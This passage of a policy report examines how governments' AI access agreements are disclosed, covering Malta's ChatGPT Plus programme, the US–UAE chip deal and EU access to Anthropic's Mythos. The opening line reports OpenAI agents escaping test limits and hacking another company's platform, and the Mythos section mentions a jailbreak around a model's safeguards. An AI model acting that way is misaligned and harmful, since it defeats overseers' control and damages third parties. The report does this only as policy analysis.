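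In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments from frontier AI companies were still sufficient after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked another company's platform. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), is more about safety than access, but an access commitment that a company can drop at will has the same weakness.

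Neither the memoranda nor the contract meets the needs of a state seeking assured access. The OpenAI memorandum is public but guarantees nothing. The Ministry of Justice contract creates enforceable duties, but the public cannot read the parts that would determine when OpenAI may cut off the service.

### Disclosure status of the four terms

| Term | OpenAI memorandum | Ministry of Justice contract | What remains open |
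|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Official text: none set | Official text for the totals; price schedule and payment terms redacted | How many licences the ministry has bought beyond the first 2,500 |
| Data handling | Official text: none set | Official text for general rules on personal data; party's summary for UK storage; agreement with OpenAI redacted | Rules on training, retention and OpenAI staff's access to prompts |
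| Exclusivity | Official text: none set; an Australian freedom-of-information release describes it as non-exclusive | Not found in the readable text | Whether the redacted licence restricts the ministry's use of other products |
| Termination | Official text: none set | Official text for the length and the ministry's right to give notice; licence terms redacted | OpenAI's right to suspend or withdraw the service, and whether the ministry extended the contract |

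## Malta's nationwide ChatGPT Plus agreement and two school deals

The reported proposal to give everyone in Britain ChatGPT Plus had no known result, but Malta, a country of just over half a million people, announced a similar deal on 16 May 2026. Anyone aged 14 or over who finishes a two-hour AI course can get a free one-year subscription. The government publicised the offer widely, but in November it refused to give parliament a copy of the agreement.

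### What the government and OpenAI announced

Malta announced the course in October 2025, in its 2026 budget. Deputy Prime Minister Ian Borg then held meetings in Silicon Valley, and Maltese diplomats put OpenAI in touch with the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), a public body that regulates and promotes new technology. The two sides finished their discussions "in a short time", according to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026).

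That press release describes the offer to the public in detail. MDIA developed the course with the University of Malta. It is online, free and available in Maltese and English, and people sign in with their eID, the state's electronic identity. Those who finish can choose a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal with Copilot.

OpenAI's announcement (2026) describes a partnership to bring ChatGPT Plus "to all Maltese citizens" and does not mention the Microsoft option. Someone who read only this announcement would assume that everyone who passes the course becomes an OpenAI subscriber, and would overestimate what Malta might owe the company.

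Neither announcement gives a price, a rule on how OpenAI may use subscribers' prompts, or the grounds for either side to withdraw. Landauro reported for Reuters on the day of the launch that OpenAI had not disclosed the financial details. The legal form is also unclear. OpenAI calls the deal a partnership, while Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* calls it a contract. It probably has firmer terms than the British memoranda, since it supports a service that thousands of people now use, but OpenAI's obligations cannot be confirmed without the text.

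### From the course to the subscription

Three days after the launch, a participant published a walkthrough with screenshots, *How to Claim One Year of ChatGPT Plus in Malta* (Zheng, 2026). Users watch a video message from the minister, which they cannot skip, then log in with their eID, fill in a profile and accept terms and conditions. They take three short courses on Coursera, a commercial learning platform, and pass an exam on each. After a final questionnaire, they choose a product and receive an activation code by email.

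This is modest but independent evidence that the offer was real. Any resident of Malta with an eID can take the course and see whether a code arrives, without having seen the agreement. Nobody could have run a similar check on OpenAI's memorandum with Britain. The Maltese check cannot show whether OpenAI owes Malta anything beyond the codes, or whether the codes will keep working for the full year.

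A disclaimer on MDIA's programme page, *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*, is the closest thing to a public contract term. It describes each subscriber's licence as "personal, revocable, non-exclusive, non-transferable" and free for 12 months from activation. MDIA has no obligation to renew the licence or pay for a further period. Subscribers may not sell their licences or give them away.

The disclaimer sets limits for the people who use the service and does not bind OpenAI. The word "revocable" does not establish who may revoke a licence, for what reason or with how much notice. "Non-exclusive" here means that other people can hold the same kind of licence, so it does not show whether Malta may deal with OpenAI's competitors. The page still describes the course as under development, so the terms users now accept after logging in may differ.

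### The refusal in parliament

In July, Labour MP Romilda Zarb put the first parliamentary question about the programme to Silvio Schembri, the Labour minister for the economy, technology and strategic projects, asking about its progress. He replied that more than 29,000 people had registered in the first seven weeks and that 15,839 of them had completed all three courses and received a subscription, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026).

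On 14 October, in parliamentary question 3564, the opposition MP Darren Carabott asked Schembri to formally present a copy of the agreement to the Maltese parliament. Schembri refused in the sitting of 3 November, saying it contained confidential and commercially sensitive information, but offered to let Carabott see it in person if the viewing remained confidential. The Maltese newspaper Illum reported the exchange the next day under the headline *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* ("The government refuses to publish the agreement with OpenAI because of commercially sensitive information").

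In the same answer, Schembri gave updated figures, saying that about 50,000 people had applied for the course and about 32,000 had completed it. He gave no details of the agreement's financial value, its commercial conditions or the parties' specific obligations.

The answer does show that a document exists, that the government holds it and that the minister considers at least part of it commercially sensitive. As with other AI contracts, commercial sensitivity is a stronger reason for withholding the price than for withholding a clause on how long OpenAI keeps Maltese teenagers' prompts, for example. Britain's Ministry of Justice published a redacted copy of its ChatGPT contract. Illum does not report that Schembri offered a redacted copy or explained why redaction would not be enough.

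The offer to Carabott would let one legislator inspect the terms in confidence. He might be able to tell whether the price was reasonable, but he could not publish it or quote any clause that worried him. Illum does not report whether he could take notes or bring a lawyer. No public account shows whether he accepted the offer.

The other route is a request under Malta's Freedom of Information Act, though no such request for the OpenAI agreement appears to be public. An unrelated case before the Information and Data Protection Commissioner (IDPC), *Ivan Camilleri vs Malita Investments p.l.c* (2026), gives an idea of the pace. On 30 November 2025 Camilleri asked Malita Investments, which counts as a public authority under the Act, for its executives' contracts and a list of payments to its directors. The company refused on 1 January, and the dispute went to the Commissioner. Someone requesting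 the OpenAI agreement would probably meet the minister's argument about commercial sensitivity again but could appeal a refusal, whereas Carabott's question gave him no comparable appeal on the merits.

### What Malta might be paying

ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. If all 32,000 people who had completed the course by November had taken it at that price, the total would be:

32,000 × $240 = $7.68 million

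For the whole population the figure is far larger:

574,000 × $240 = $137.8 million

Emerging Europe uses the same population but puts the total at about $130 million. The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) also gives $130 million, which is consistent with its population figure of 540,000. Both totals assume that every resident enrols, but children under 14 cannot, and completions by November equalled less than 6% of the population.

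The smaller figure is closer to actual use, but it is not the price either. Some of the 32,000 chose Microsoft's product, and the government has not published the split. Others may have received a code and never activated it. Quartz (2026) notes that the $20 rate is the US price. A government ordering thousands of subscriptions would also expect a discount, and The Next Web presumes that OpenAI gave a deep one.

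OpenAI had a commercial reason to be generous. The Next Web argues that growth in paid subscriptions is slowing in mature markets because most people willing to pay $20 a month on their own have already signed up. A government can bring in people who would never have considered subscribing, and some of them may start paying after the free year.

The structure of the payment matters as much as the discount. A simple version would be:

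payment to OpenAI = fixed fee + (price per subscription × number of ChatGPT subscriptions)

If there is no fixed fee and Malta pays no more than the US retail price, it could have owed at most $7.68 million for subscriptions by early November. If half of those who finished chose Copilot and OpenAI gave Malta the 50% discount it later gave US agencies, the bill would be 16,000 × $120, or $1.92 million. But if Malta paid a flat fee to cover the entire population, neither calculation would be much help, because the cost would be the same whether 32,000 people signed up or 300,000.

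Malta may also have paid very little, as American agencies did when OpenAI charged them $1 each. Two statements weakly suggest that it paid something. MDIA's disclaimer rules out any duty to "fund subsequent periods", which suggests that public money funded the first one. In GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?*, MDIA's chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, hoped the government might "invest again" if the first year went well. Both statements could refer to the course or the Microsoft subscriptions rather than a payment to OpenAI.

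The only official sum in the announcement is the €100 million that the 2026 budget allocates to digitalisation. Emerging Europe reports that part of this went to the partnership. The government's press release does not make that link, and it lists the Internet of Things, cybersecurity, virtual reality, blockchain and robotics among the other uses of the money. The allocation is therefore a poor guide to the deal's cost.

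Emerging Europe calculates that a Maltese-style programme for the United Kingdom would cost more than £10 billion at retail prices. The £2 billion reported from the British talks would therefore imply a discount of at least 80% if it covered a year or more. Malta could offer a supplier far fewer users, but being first may have given it some bargaining power because OpenAI could show the result to other governments. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, said at the launch that he hoped others would follow.

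### Whose data, and under which rules

Malta's agreement covers private individuals, including teenagers, while most of the agreements discussed so far cover civil servants or soldiers at work. People in Malta may ask ChatGPT about their health, marriages or homework, so the data handling terms affect them more personally than they would a ministry. Yet those terms are among the least documented parts of the deal.

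Emerging Europe observed that Malta had not fully published the terms on which OpenAI processes, stores and trains on prompts. OpenAI's commitment not to train on American agencies' data covers ChatGPT Enterprise, not the consumer product that Maltese subscribers receive. The Maltese agreement may or may not give them more protection than other subscribers have.

Emerging Europe also warned that the eID requirement links people's use of ChatGPT to a national identity record. Zheng's walkthrough supports only the weaker conclusion that the state can know who claimed a subscription. Users authorise the course platform to read details from their eID, and the platform asks about nationality, employment and education. The activation code then goes to the email address registered with the eID, and the user redeems it on ChatGPT's own site. Whether anyone could connect a named person to their prompts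 depends on what MDIA and OpenAI tell each other about the codes, which a data annex would normally specify.

MDIA's *Data Protection Policy*, a general policy that is not part of this programme, requires third parties to handle personal data in line with EU rules but disclaims responsibility for the privacy statements of other websites that MDIA's sites link to. If MDIA takes the same position on ChatGPT Plus, subscribers with a complaint about how their prompts are handled would have to rely on OpenAI's privacy terms and EU law.

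### Dependence on one supplier and the second year

Critics see the free year as a way to create customers. Pierre-Carl Langlais, a French AI researcher and co-founder of the AI company Pleias, compared it to how Amazon and Microsoft built their cloud businesses by "offering a ton of credits and then you're locked". Emerging Europe adds that Malta has built its national literacy programme around one company's product and could not easily move people to a competitor without dismantling the programme.

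The second claim is overstated because it overlooks the Microsoft option. The course is also fairly independent of the supplier. Brincat told GovInsider that MDIA went to the University of Malta for the content instead of leaving it to OpenAI, and that the course focuses on ethics rather than how to use a product. He called the subscription a carrot to get people through the lessons. Malta could keep the course and offer a different incentive next year. Langlais's point about habit is harder to answer, since someone who has used one assistant for a year has a reason to stay with it.

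According to GovInsider, 46.5% of Malta's population was using generative AI before the programme began, a share that only Denmark and Estonia exceeded in Europe. The deal may give these people a better version of a tool they already had, or a free year of a subscription they were already paying for. The public benefit may therefore be smaller than the retail value of the subscriptions. But if the aim is responsible use, having so many existing users is a good reason to offer the course.

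The first subscriptions will run out in May 2027. Brincat said the government had not decided whether to fund a second year. If it does not, subscribers can pay $20 a month themselves or return to the free version of ChatGPT. Renewing 32,000 subscriptions at the full US price would cost another $7.68 million, and the number of subscribers is still growing.

Because each licence lasts 12 months from activation, someone who activates a code in December 2026 should have access until December 2027. OpenAI's obligations under the agreement presumably last at least as long, but the public cannot check this, or find out what would happen if OpenAI discontinued ChatGPT Plus or the US government ordered it to stop serving foreign customers. OpenAI's general rules for partner promotional codes let it cancel a code or an account without refund if it suspects misuse or fraud, or to comply with the law.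 Nothing published shows whether these rules apply to Malta's codes. If they do, a legal order could end a Maltese subscription, and the only remedy would be whatever the unpublished agreement gives the government.

### The school agreements in Estonia and Greece

In its Malta announcement, OpenAI names Estonia and Greece as countries where it already works with governments on national education. In February 2025 Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, announced AI Leap 2025, a programme to give 20,000 secondary-school students ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for schools and universities, from 1 September. According to Emerging Europe, which contrasts this with Malta's approach, she opened talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic at the outset. Negotiating with two companies gives a small country some leverage over price and data rules even if it chooses only one, because each company knows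 it could lose the deal.

Greece signed a partnership with OpenAI in September 2025 to bring the company's technology to secondary schools and start-ups, as The Next Web reported. Emerging Europe dates a Greek partnership to early 2026, so it may be referring to a later agreement or have the date wrong.

The school deals serve pupils, and a school can set rules for their accounts and answer to parents for them. Malta instead gives a code to individuals, who then deal with OpenAI directly. A school agreement would therefore probably cover pupils' data in more detail.

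The reports and announcements about Malta mention Estonia and Greece only in passing and do not cover signed texts, costs, student data rules, end dates or refusals to disclose for those countries' agreements. Either government may have published all of this in its own language, so "Not assessed" below means that the status is undetermined, not that a search found nothing.

### Disclosure status of the four terms

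| Term | Malta | Estonia | Greece | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Not found in public; the minister refused to publish the agreement | Not assessed | Not assessed | Whether Malta pays a flat fee or per subscription, and how many people chose ChatGPT |
| Data handling | Not found in public for prompts; party's summary for MDIA's general policy | Not assessed | Not assessed | Whether Maltese subscribers have any protection beyond OpenAI's consumer terms |
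| Exclusivity | Party's summary, by implication: the government also offers a Microsoft product | Press report of talks with two suppliers; terms not assessed | Not assessed | Whether Malta's agreement limits what it may offer in later years |
| Termination | Official text for users' licences: 12 months, revocable, no duty to renew; OpenAI's rights not found in public | Press report of the start date; other terms not assessed | Press report of the signing date; other terms not assessed | Whether OpenAI must honour each licence for its full year |

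## The US–UAE agreement on AI infrastructure and access

Malta, Estonia and Greece could get ChatGPT by negotiating with OpenAI, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also had to negotiate with the US government because it wanted large data centres with advanced AI chips, which American companies could not export there without a licence. On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced an agreement on chips, data centres and investment. Its commitments on the supply of advanced AI mostly concerned hardware. Neither government appears to have published the text.

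### Which documents exist

A White House fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) refers to an "AI agreement" that the two countries signed the day it was released. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* is a four-paragraph statement about the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership framework. It mentions "a set of joint commitments" but does not list them. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) posted the same statement under the same title on 16 May.

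At least one signed document exists. A photograph in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward* shows US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signing an agreement to build a data centre campus. The other signatory is Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund. It is unclear whether the campus agreement, the "AI agreement" and the framework are three documents or one.

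Commercial contracts supplement the government agreement. The first project was Stargate UAE, a data centre for OpenAI. The Emirati ambassador to Washington called it the partnership's "first mover" in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025). An older agreement between Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 sets rules on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls these rules binding but does not reproduce them.

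| Document | Disclosure status |
|---|---|
| Government framework or "AI agreement", May 2025 | Party's summary; text not found in public |
| Campus agreement, May 2025 | Party's summary; text not found in public |
| Stargate UAE contracts | Party's summary from OpenAI; texts not found in public |
| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement, April 2024 | Party's summary from the UAE embassy |
| Export licences from before July 2026 | Party's summary and press reports |
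| US export rule, July 2026 | Official text |

### The main terms

The most specific Emirati commitment concerns investment. According to the White House fact sheet, the UAE must invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as its own. The fact sheet does not explain how to count American capacity towards this requirement. Suppose the UAE has one gigawatt (GW) of data centres at home, and an Emirati fund pays a tenth of the cost of a 1GW site in Texas. The UAE has met its obligation if the whole site counts, but is 900 megawatts (MW) short if only the Emirati share does. The fact sheet also gives no deadline for the American sites.

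The division of labour on the Emirati side is clearer. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build a ten-square-mile campus with 5GW of capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run very large data centres. Lutnick said American companies would operate the sites and sell cloud services across the region. EnterpriseAM reported that G42 builds Stargate UAE, which accounts for 1GW of the capacity, and that OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Neither Commerce statement sets aside any capacity for the Emirati government, so the host country may be treated like any other customer.

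No official statement from May 2025 gives a number of chips. The widely repeated figure of 500,000 a year comes from unnamed sources who told Reuters that the UAE "could be allowed" to import that many of Nvidia's best chips, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. In February 2026, *Kamlager-Dove Pursues Investigation into Corrupt Trump, UAE AI Chip Deal*, from Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office, dropped that caution and described a decision by Trump to approve the export of 500,000 chips, as if this were an official total.

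The Reuters figure is at least plausible. Assume that each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, needs about 2 kilowatts:

500,000 chips × 2 kW = 1 GW

One year's imports would then fill Stargate UAE, and five years' would fill the campus. This match with the building plans does not show that the figure is in the agreement. The official statements also give no split of the chips between G42 and the American companies.

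The security terms are meant to prevent diversion, in which someone barred by US law obtains the chips or uses them remotely. American officials worry most about China. The UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, and both governments promised stricter checks on who uses the computing power. G42 is also piloting a monitoring system, the Common Operating Picture, which the embassy describes as tracking "every token and workload" and giving US partners a live view. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the system voluntary, so it may not be a term of the agreement.

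The embassy's description of this monitoring leaves open whether American partners would see only which customers are using the chips or also learn something about what those customers are doing. The campus is meant to serve people up to 3,200 km away, nearly half the world's population, most of whom live in countries that had no part in the agreement.

### The claim of free ChatGPT Plus

OpenAI announced Stargate UAE a week after Trump's visit. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI wrote that under the partnership the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", so that people anywhere in it could use the company's technology. The announcement does not mention free accounts or ChatGPT Plus.

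Press coverage went further than the announcement. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, a post on an engineering society's blog, says that, according to OpenAI, an "enhanced version" of ChatGPT would be free nationwide, but it quotes no one. A similar claim then spread, that every UAE resident would get ChatGPT Plus for free. People Matters, a business news site, compared that claim with the announcement and concluded that it appeared to be inaccurate.

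OpenAI clarified that the deal meant nationwide access and did not include free personal subscriptions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UAE signs partnership with OpenAI for nationwide ChatGPT access*. The article's photo caption still describes the UAE as "set to receive access to ChatGPT Plus".

So the claim misstated what OpenAI had promised. The blog's attribution does not rule out that the claim began as a loose remark to reporters. OpenAI's actual promise is less clear. According to the Jerusalem Post, free versions of ChatGPT were inaccessible in the UAE. If so, enabling the service would be a real change. But OpenAI's announcement does not identify a restriction it would lift or give a date, so residents have nothing definite to check, unlike with Malta's offer.

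### From licences to a public rule

After the May 2025 announcement, exporters still needed licences from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship any chips. Two months later the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said teams were still working "to get chips moving", The National (2025) reported. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) attributes the delay to bureaucratic fights within the US administration.

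Bloomberg reported that the US had approved billions of dollars of Nvidia exports, according to PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports*. The Commerce Department also announced on X that it had authorised advanced chips for G42. These accounts are much less informative than the licences, which would normally identify the quantity, the permitted users and any security conditions.

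On 10 July 2026 BIS replaced much of this licensing with a rule published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). UAE government agencies may receive advanced chips without a licence, but this approval does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. The rule also approves eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It approves two Emirati companies as well, G42 and Core42. BIS states only that it intends to favourably review licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

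Unlike the American companies' approvals, which have no expiry date, the approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The two must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again, but BIS does not define the phrase in the rule. Moving a headquarters to the United States would be a modest change, while selling a majority of the shares to Americans would end the UAE's control of its leading AI company.

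BIS describes the rule as "consistent with" the May 2025 framework but does not quote the framework. The rule is a unilateral American regulation, so it gives the UAE permission without a promise that it will last. BIS adopted the rule without advance notice or public comment because export rules are exempt from those requirements, and could presumably repeal it just as quickly. In November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS also warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion.

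The nearest thing to an access guarantee is a statement that the State Department emailed to journalists after the two governments' working group met in March 2026. It reaffirmed a commitment to "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). That wording may reflect a clause in the agreement, but it does not specify who judges compliance or what the UAE could do if Washington judged unfairly. It also covers chips but not models, which became a more important gap after the 2026 suspension of foreign access to models.

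### What had arrived and opened by December 2026

In May 2026, a year after the announcement, Al Otaiba confirmed that the first Nvidia chips had reached the UAE. The National (2026) reported that Emirati assurances about keeping the chips out of the wrong hands were vital to the American decision. The embassy's account of the delivery does not give the number of chips delivered.

In August the Abu Dhabi firm Aleria deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). Aleria is not on the July list. Its expansion includes a data centre in the United States, so some of those chips may not have needed to enter the UAE.

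Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was quietly revising the 5GW project after Iranian attacks (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, describes the new plan as a network of smaller, hardened sites. If those reports are right, the campus that the two presidents unveiled may never be built as a single site, and outsiders cannot tell whether the change required amending the agreement.

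By 8 December, a G42 subsidiary had finished two buildings for the first 200MW at the original site (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*; Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). The buildings were entering commissioning, the testing of equipment before regular use. OpenAI had expected 200MW to "go live in 2026", but with about three weeks left in the year, there was no public evidence that the buildings were running its models. The embassy had forecast 500MW for the whole campus in 2026, a target the campus will almost certainly miss.

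Outsiders can therefore check the construction against a stated target, but the governments have published no commitment on chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 200MW would support about 100,000 chips, a fifth of the yearly figure that Reuters reported. Licence-free trade may make the chips even harder to count, because exporters no longer have to apply to BIS for each approved buyer. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the matching investment terms require the UAE to have already paid for 200MW in America once there is 200MW in Abu Dhabi.

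### Requests from Congress

The first objections were to the policy itself. Four days after the announcement, eight Democratic senators wrote to the Secretaries of Commerce and State, warning that China might gain access to the chips and that American start-ups would wait longer for theirs. The senators urged the administration to reconsider but did not ask for the text of the agreement (Senate Democrats, 2025). In February 2026, Warren and three colleagues pushed for a Senate vote to condemn the chip exports (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor*, 2026). A week later, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate.

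On 5 August, after the July rule, Warren wrote to Lutnick asking for copies of any analysis of the risk that chips shipped to G42 might serve China's military or intelligence agencies (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She noted that the UAE is the only country in its new export category that belongs to none of the multilateral export control groups. She also cited a Politico report that the administration had overruled warnings from its own staff.

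The most direct request came on 19 August, when Rep. Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent a letter asking for the text of "any government-to-government agreements or Memoranda of Understanding" with the UAE on export controls or diversion (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They set a deadline of 2 September. The public letters do not show whether the department replied, or what it sent. The request suggests that two members who oversee export controls had not seen the text 15 months after the signing, even though the State Department must by law send Congress the texts of international agreements (Congressional Research Service, *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*).

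### Whether the text should be public

The security case for confidentiality is stronger here than for most of the agreements above. Iran named the Abu Dhabi project as a target, so a description of its layout or power supply could help an attacker. Details of the tracking system could help a smuggler evade it. The bargaining argument that suppliers make for keeping prices confidential also applies, because the United States was negotiating with Saudi Arabia in the same week and OpenAI wanted ten national partnerships in its first phase.

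These arguments do not apply to every term of the agreement. An attacker would learn little from the formula for matching investment or the grounds on which the United States may stop exports. BIS has already published the list of approved companies and the expiry date for G42, which are at least as commercially sensitive as those terms. The bargaining argument also supports disclosure, since a government considering a similar deal would want to know what the UAE gave up.

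The allegations about private interests add to the case for disclosure. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42. According to Kamlager-Dove and Meeks, he bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's sons co-founded, days before Trump's inauguration, and the public learned of it only a year later. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* counts at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE. The report is partisan, and the sequence does not prove that the investment influenced any of those actions. BIS gives other reasons for the July rule, including Emirati help in the war with Iran. Publishing the agreement would let outsiders judge whether the security commitments were a reasonable return for the chips, though it would not settle the dispute about motive.

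Snyder's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds gaps in governance and oversight in the Emirati and Saudi deals and recommends more formal arrangements. Publishing a redacted version of the US–UAE agreement could meet much of the demand for scrutiny while protecting the site.

### Disclosure status of the four terms

Al Otaiba has said that the UAE is "all in on American tech" and is not hedging. That is a statement of policy, and the agreement itself may or may not require exclusivity (see the entry below).

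| Term | Disclosure status | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Party's summary for the investment commitment; press report for the value of approved chip exports | What the UAE pays for chips and computing power, and how the two sides count matching investment |
| Data handling | Party's summary for customer checks and G42's tracking system | What US partners can see, and whose law protects users in other countries |
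| Exclusivity | Party's summary for the reservation of computing power; official text for the companies that may receive chips without a licence | Whether the agreement bars Chinese technology, and how it divides the chips |
| Termination | Official text for the expiry of G42's approval; party's summary for "continued" access; clause not found in public | Who judges security compliance, and what notice or remedy the UAE has |

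## European access to Anthropic's Mythos and US control over release

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and within hours Anthropic had switched them off for everyone. The order used the same body of law that governs chip exports, which the US government opened to the UAE a month later. The European Union was then negotiating access to Mythos, the more restricted of the two models, for its cybersecurity agency. The agency received access by September, on terms that neither side has published. The US government has also withheld the framework it uses to review new models before release.

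### From the April release to the June offer

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a restricted model, offered only to approved organisations because it could be misused. Mythos finds security flaws in software and writes working code to exploit them, so it could help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. Anthropic limited it to members of Project Glasswing, a coalition of more than 40 organisations including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google. Members could use it only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. They used it to find more than 10,000 serious and previously unknown flaws in the first month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*.

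Most early users of Mythos were American. Britain's AI Security Institute could test the model, but no EU authority could. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank pressed for access because Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks use and EU authorities could not see the findings.

American officials were trying to influence who got the model even before the June order. The *AI Discovered Vulnerability Coordination Letter* from Representative Latta's office cites an April Wall Street Journal article headlined "White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model". A headline is weak evidence, but it suggests that Anthropic was already not entirely free to choose its customers.

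According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined in the spring to meet members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed" once its enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act began in August.

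Those powers probably would not have given ENISA what it wanted. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that from 2 August the Commission would be able to demand access to AI models, but The Next Web argued that the Act cannot compel an American company to share its most powerful model. The Commission may well be able to inspect a model to judge its risks. But ENISA also wanted to use Mythos to find flaws in European systems, and a regulator's right of inspection does not obviously cover that.

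Anthropic and the Commission met four or five times, and Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

### The conditions under negotiation

An ENISA spokesperson confirmed the offer but said that the two sides had yet to settle the conditions. The Commission would not elaborate on the terms. A source told Pisonero Hernández that the European side still needed a framework for "secure access" to the model.

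The press did report one of the disputed conditions. The two sides were discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

Mythos has to read software to find its flaws. If ENISA used it over a network, the code would go to computers run by Anthropic or a cloud provider, and the list of flaws would be produced there. Anthropic has a safety reason to keep such records. For Fable 5, the model it released to the general public in June, it requires 30-day retention of customer data so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). If ENISA accepted the same rule, an American company could hold descriptions of flaws in European government systems for a month, possibly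 before anyone had repaired them. Without such records, Anthropic would find it harder to notice if someone at ENISA, or an intruder in its network, misused the model. A more private arrangement was technically possible, since the Pentagon had obtained a version of Claude whose prompts Anthropic could not read.

The Next Web suggested two other likely sticking points: which systems ENISA could test and how it could share findings with member states. These were informed guesses, but member states would certainly care about how findings were shared.

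Price was probably a smaller obstacle. Glasswing members paid $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Suppose ENISA gave the model 100 million tokens of code and received 10 million tokens of analysis:

(100 × $25) + (10 × $125) = $3,750

A thorough search would cost more because the model might read the same code many times, but the total would still be small for an EU agency. The Next Web reported that the two sides had not settled whether ENISA would pay commercial rates.

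### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic announced Fable 5, with strong safeguards against cyber misuse, and Mythos 5, for approved organisations. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over related government records, states that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

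The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. After reviewing a demonstration, the company concluded that the technique exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a very different account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without seeing the demonstration.

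Bloomberg published the leaked letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In it, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported from Bloomberg's copy. Two days after the leak, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, still relied on "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts" to describe the order's legal form.

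### Whether using a model is an export

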